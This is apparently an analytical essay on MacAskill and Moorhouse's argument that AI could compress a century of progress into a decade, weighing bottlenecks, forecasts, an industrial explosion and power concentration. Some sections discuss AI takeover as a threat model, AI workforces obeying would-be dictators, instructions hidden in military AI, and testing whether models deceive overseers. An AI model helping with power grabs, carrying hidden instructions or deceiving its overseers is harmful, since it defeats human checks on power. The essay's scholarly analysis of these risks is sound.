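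They also report that errors in using machine learning have affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. This is good evidence about human scientists using AI under today's incentives, but it applies less well to AI researchers that could read every paper and check every result. Still, if people have to understand and accept findings before anyone acts on them, human attention remains scarce, and λ could fall well below 0.75.

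### Uneven progress in 2026

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are now the closest examples of what happens when AI can do most of the thinking in a field. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem. In November, AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI established VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed the same month.

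Medicine has moved much more slowly. In September, Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a lung drug it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Only two or three such waits in a row would fit in a decade, no matter how quickly AI finds new candidates.

Benjamin Jones, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, predicted this pattern, expecting much larger gains in pure mathematics than in drug development or particle physics. He disagrees with them about how to combine the fields into a measure of overall progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy research could make up for none in medicine.

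That works for intellectual advances in general but not for TFP, because advances in a field count towards TFP only to the extent that they raise what the economy can produce. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, which is less than two years of normal TFP growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive, which is part of the problem. A surge in mathematics alone would therefore not count as a century of progress in their model. It could contribute to one if the theorems led to better engineering, medicines or machines, but those applications would run into the physical limits again.

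AI has had little visible effect on the wider economy so far. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Weak productivity figures don't settle the question, because MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect them before parity, as would the economists who stress bottlenecks. A better test would be a field in which AI already does nearly all the thinking but people still run the experiments. If useful results there came several times faster without matching growth in laboratories, the elasticity would have to be higher than the economists' estimates.

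### Expert forecasts

Researchers have long been divided on whether AI would speed up technology this much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked about an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. Answers to a differently worded question were more cautious. The median chance of explosive progress was 20% within two years of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 80% within thirty years.

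Those answers are now mainly of historical interest. The same survey's combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, but it took about three. The respondents were badly wrong about how soon AI would do mathematics, but that error doesn't show whether they were also wrong about what would follow.

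The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a newer survey, covers the economy rather than technological progress directly. It reports that economists expect AI to become much more capable by 2030 but TFP to stay close to its historical trend. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and 38 forecasters with strong track records. The economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, experts forecast GDP growth of only around 4% a year by 2050. A century in a decade would require TFP alone to grow about 13% a year, though AI could surpass people at many tasks without being able to replace nearly all researchers.

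## Why the speed would matter even if AI were aligned: historical comparison and strategic reasoning

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century in a decade by imagining that everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this version of history, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months after that. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a very different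 and riskier course.

The argument depends on uneven acceleration, because if everything sped up equally, people included, the same events would just happen faster. Better technology doesn't make people think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second thought experiment, in which technology develops at its historical pace but people are awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. They also cite a key US meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine in 2020, which took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice. At ten times the normal pace, technology would advance by about five months' worth in those 15 days.

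The figure of 31 hours for the Cuban missile crisis applies only if everything speeds up. The pace of ships, diplomats and tired advisers largely set the length of the real crisis, and faster research would not have sped them up much. With uneven acceleration, the crisis might still have lasted nearly two weeks, but the time to learn between crises would have shrunk much more. The superpowers had 17 years between Hiroshima and the Cuban crisis to get used to nuclear weapons, and in the compressed decade they would have had about 21 months.

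This analogy helps explain why slow institutions become a problem when technology moves fast, but it doesn't establish how likely a disaster is, and it leaves out the help that AI itself could give. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might improve decisions a lot, but they expect human brains and official schedules to remain the bottleneck. They don't claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress overall. The problem would also arise with less than a tenfold speed-up. If physical bottlenecks held progress to 35 years' worth in a decade, institutions would still have less than a third of the usual time to respond to each development.

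### Two problems that alignment would not solve

MacAskill and Moorhouse list grand challenges that include AI takeover, new weapons, extreme concentration of power, the permanent entrenchment of one group's values, the treatment of digital minds, the division of outer space, reckless competition and damage to public reasoning. They also include opportunities, such as sharing enormous new wealth, and allow for problems nobody has thought of yet.

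Even if AI were aligned, people could use it to seize power. Dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An AI workforce that obeyed the ruler would remove this check, and aligning it more closely with the ruler's commands would make the problem worse. A sitting leader could use such a workforce to stay in office illegally. Insiders could hide instructions in military AI systems, or a foreign enemy could hack them. A company at the technological frontier might build its own automated army. Once in power, a regime could keep its AI workforce loyal indefinitely by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing the workforce with fresh copies.

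A small economic lead could also become overwhelming. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that is one year ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an economy of size e^(t²), whose growth rate keeps rising. A country one unit of time ahead then has an economy e^(2t+1) times as large as its rival's, or about 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. The example makes the strong assumption that the rival never catches up by copying the leader's technology.

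MacAskill and Moorhouse take the point about rulers and supporters from established political science, but the claim that AI could replace those supporters is a forecast. It seems plausible that this could happen quite early, because AI could take over administration, surveillance and hacking without many robots. They propose spreading data centres and chip production across democracies, and training AI to refuse to help with power grabs. Someone also has to decide in advance what an AI should do if it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the two conflict. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so.

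Claims on space could concentrate power without a coup. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and asteroids hold large amounts of materials that are scarce here. The first country or company to build industry in space could dominate the others without attacking them or making them poorer. Rivals would still have to lift their equipment out of Earth's gravity, while the leader would already have industry in space.

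Whoever first reached another star system might also keep it indefinitely, if settled systems are easy to defend. MacAskill and Moorhouse think they would be, partly because a cloud of dust could destroy a ship arriving near the speed of light. They also calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes, one for each galaxy within reach, to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. This is a theoretical minimum that leaves out inefficiency and the energy needed to slow down on arrival.

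MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring UN approval for claims on space resources, perhaps only once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's, and broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. A treaty with these rules could make an early land grab in space clearly illegal, so other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. It could not restrain a country that had already become far stronger than all the others.

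### From ideas to factories

Space industry, drone armies and much larger nuclear arsenals all need factories. This is in tension with the paper's argument that progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could be enough for a century of progress in a decade. A century of that kind of progress might bring powerful surveillance and persuasion, but it would not by itself build a space industry.

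MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could also drive an industrial explosion. Until now, adding machines has brought diminishing returns because people still had to run them. If AI and robots could do almost all skilled work, factories could build robots that build more factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse see controlling robots as mainly a problem of better algorithms and bigger AI models, so abundant cognitive labour would lead to abundant physical labour. Mass production would then make robots cheaper. If robot prices followed those of solar panels, which fall about 20% each time cumulative production doubles, a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production would cut the price by about 97.5%.

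*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes two rough estimates of how fast automated production could grow. In the first, if automated factories took two years to copy themselves and devoted three quarters of their capacity to doing so, their number would double about every 2.5 years. In the second, a $100,000 robot that worked almost round the clock could replace $250,000 of labour a year and pay for itself in under six months, so the number of robots could double in that time if owners reinvested all the returns. The payback estimate is weaker evidence, because wages would fall as robots multiplied, and owners couldn't buy robots faster than manufacturers could build them.

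A later estimate falls between the two. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what industries buy from each other to calculate that physical output would double roughly every year in a fully automated economy. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder and Moorhouse discuss why that result might hold even under heavy regulation. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview (2026) objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since the calculation assumes full automation and does not forecast how long automation would take.

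Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time for robot production at about three years, with large differences between types of robot. The supply of precision reducers, a type of gear, currently limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise, but output can't grow much faster than the current trend until new factories open. Going from today's output to a billion humanoids a year would take about 16 doublings, or 48 years at the current average pace and 16 years at Binder's. To reach a billion a year within a decade, production would have to double every seven or eight months from the start.

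Growth could speed up along the way. *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. At the current pace, that would take three to fifteen years. One reader of the post objected that energy supply limits how fast solar-powered factories can copy themselves. Past production figures can't show whether growth will speed up, because robots do not yet build robots on a large scale. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) treats robots building robots as hypothetical and separates it from the ordinary manufacturing growth in its data.

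The argument may also be circular, because research held back by a shortage of laboratories would need the robots it is supposed to produce. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill describe a way to avoid this, in which industry begins with AI directing human workers and only later moves to machines that copy themselves. They also consider the case that the feedback loop would be stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that doubling the number of factories can double output without any new ideas, whereas better software depends on new discoveries.

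The industrial explosion could therefore let physical progress catch up with intellectual progress, but probably too late for many of the physical challenges to arrive in the same decade as the intellectual ones. Space industry, for example, would be less urgent than AI-assisted coups. Engineered pathogens are an exception, since they need laboratories but not a vast industrial base.

### Whether the problems can wait

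Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view could accept all these dangers and still favour deferring preparation, because human plans for space would be irrelevant if superintelligence were misaligned, and an aligned superintelligence would make better ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, including most preparation for nanotechnology and for technologies that reshape human preferences. They expect both to arrive late, but would still like a few people to develop expertise in them.

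Other problems could arrive before superintelligence can help. People could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government or an AI company, and would then control later, more capable systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because AI could take over more easily with help from people who already had some power.

Some chances to act may also close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027. The last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so early rules could still be in force during an intelligence explosion. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in post for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already have their jobs by the time anyone sees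 it coming.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever does so will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country would rather have 20% of all resources for certain than a 20% chance of having everything. The expected amount is the same, so this is true only if extra resources matter less the more a country already has. If their value rises with the square root of the amount, a certain 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2. A country with a 20% chance of winning would then accept any guaranteed share above 4%. The table extends this example with new calculations.

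| Value of resources | Chance of winning, as each side sees its own | Smallest certain share each would accept | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the amount | 20% and 80% | 20% and 80% | None |
| Square root of the amount | 20% and 80% | 4% and 64% | 32% left to divide |
| Square root of the amount | 80% and 80% | 64% and 64% | None, since the demands add up to 128% |

A deal is therefore possible if both sides are cautious and realistic about their chances. Overconfidence can rule it out. Unlimited ambition can too, because a government that wanted to spread its ideology to as many galaxies as possible would value resources almost in proportion to their amount. Enforcing a deal is even harder. Once one side has won, it has no selfish reason to share, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very challenging. They hope AI could help,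 but the tools to enforce the promise might not exist until after one side has won.

Early work could also affect who gets help from AI and what kind of help they get. Governments could update procurement and privacy rules so that officials can use advanced AI as soon as it is available. Even a few months' earlier access could matter when events move very fast. Developers could decide whether AI advisers challenge politicians or flatter them, and whether they assist with narrow self-interest. Policy could affect whether superintelligent advice reaches the public or only a few company leaders.

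Uneven acceleration can also support handing more decisions to AI. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, partly because people may be too slow to make them well. But Adelstein first wants strong evidence of alignment, stable preferences, philosophical skill and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. Meeting those conditions would take a lot of work. In a September 2026 Forethought podcast, Moorhouse doubted that AI could improve its philosophy well enough by repeatedly judging its own work. Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed whether people should be able to take back control. If people could not, a mistake in choosing the AI might be permanent.

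### If takeover is the default outcome

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, raised a more basic objection in an online exchange with Moorhouse. Colbourn argued that nobody has shown superintelligence can be aligned, and put the chance of takeover at about 90% if anyone builds it. On this view, takeover is the default outcome and outweighs every other challenge on the list, because the others matter only if people remain in control. Colbourn wants a global moratorium, which would also remove most of the other problems.

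Moorhouse agreed that anyone who considers takeover overwhelmingly likely should focus on preventing it, but thought that it would more likely than not be avoided. Moorhouse understood calling takeover the "default" to mean that it would happen without targeted countermeasures, which people may well take. A car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the other preparations, Moorhouse said, yet no couple spends the whole budget on car safety. Colbourn replied that crashes are unlikely, and compared superintelligence to a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list consider a death trap.

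In the same comment as the wedding analogy, Moorhouse compared someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. The first person should value work on preventing takeover 60 times as highly as the second does. But the first person sees a 40% chance of avoiding takeover and the second a 99% chance, so the first should value work on other challenges about 0.4 times as highly, a moderate difference compared with the 60-fold one over takeover work.

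The comparison assumes that an extra hour of work is equally likely to make a difference in either area, that the stakes are equal, and that neither area is more neglected, since the first people to work on a problem usually achieve the most. On those assumptions, the person at 60% should still value takeover work 1.5 times as highly as other work, and Colbourn, at 90%, should value it nine times as highly. Other work would have to achieve that much more per hour to be equally worthwhile. Colbourn rejected the assumptions, arguing that stopping development is the only workable way to prevent takeover and would make most other work redundant. Moorhouse conceded that the paper should perhaps have emphasised pausing more.

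Forethought's later work challenges the assumption of equal stakes. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that making the future good is about as high a priority as making sure there is one. He multiplies the chance of survival, which includes avoiding permanent disempowerment by AI without values, by how good the future would be relative to the best achievable one. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* gives an example with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best. Making survival certain would add 0.02 to the expected value, while making the future as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much.

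MacAskill says that this argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. How badly it fails depends on how good the future would otherwise be. With Colbourn's 90% chance of takeover and a future worth 10% of the best, making survival certain and perfecting the future would each add 0.09 of the best future's value. If the future were worth 50% of the best, making survival certain would add nine times as much as perfecting the future. MacAskill thinks work on improving the future is more neglected than work on survival but probably less tractable, and he calls tractability the most likely point of failure. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its overseers, but they have no comparable test of whether a space treaty will make the distant future better.
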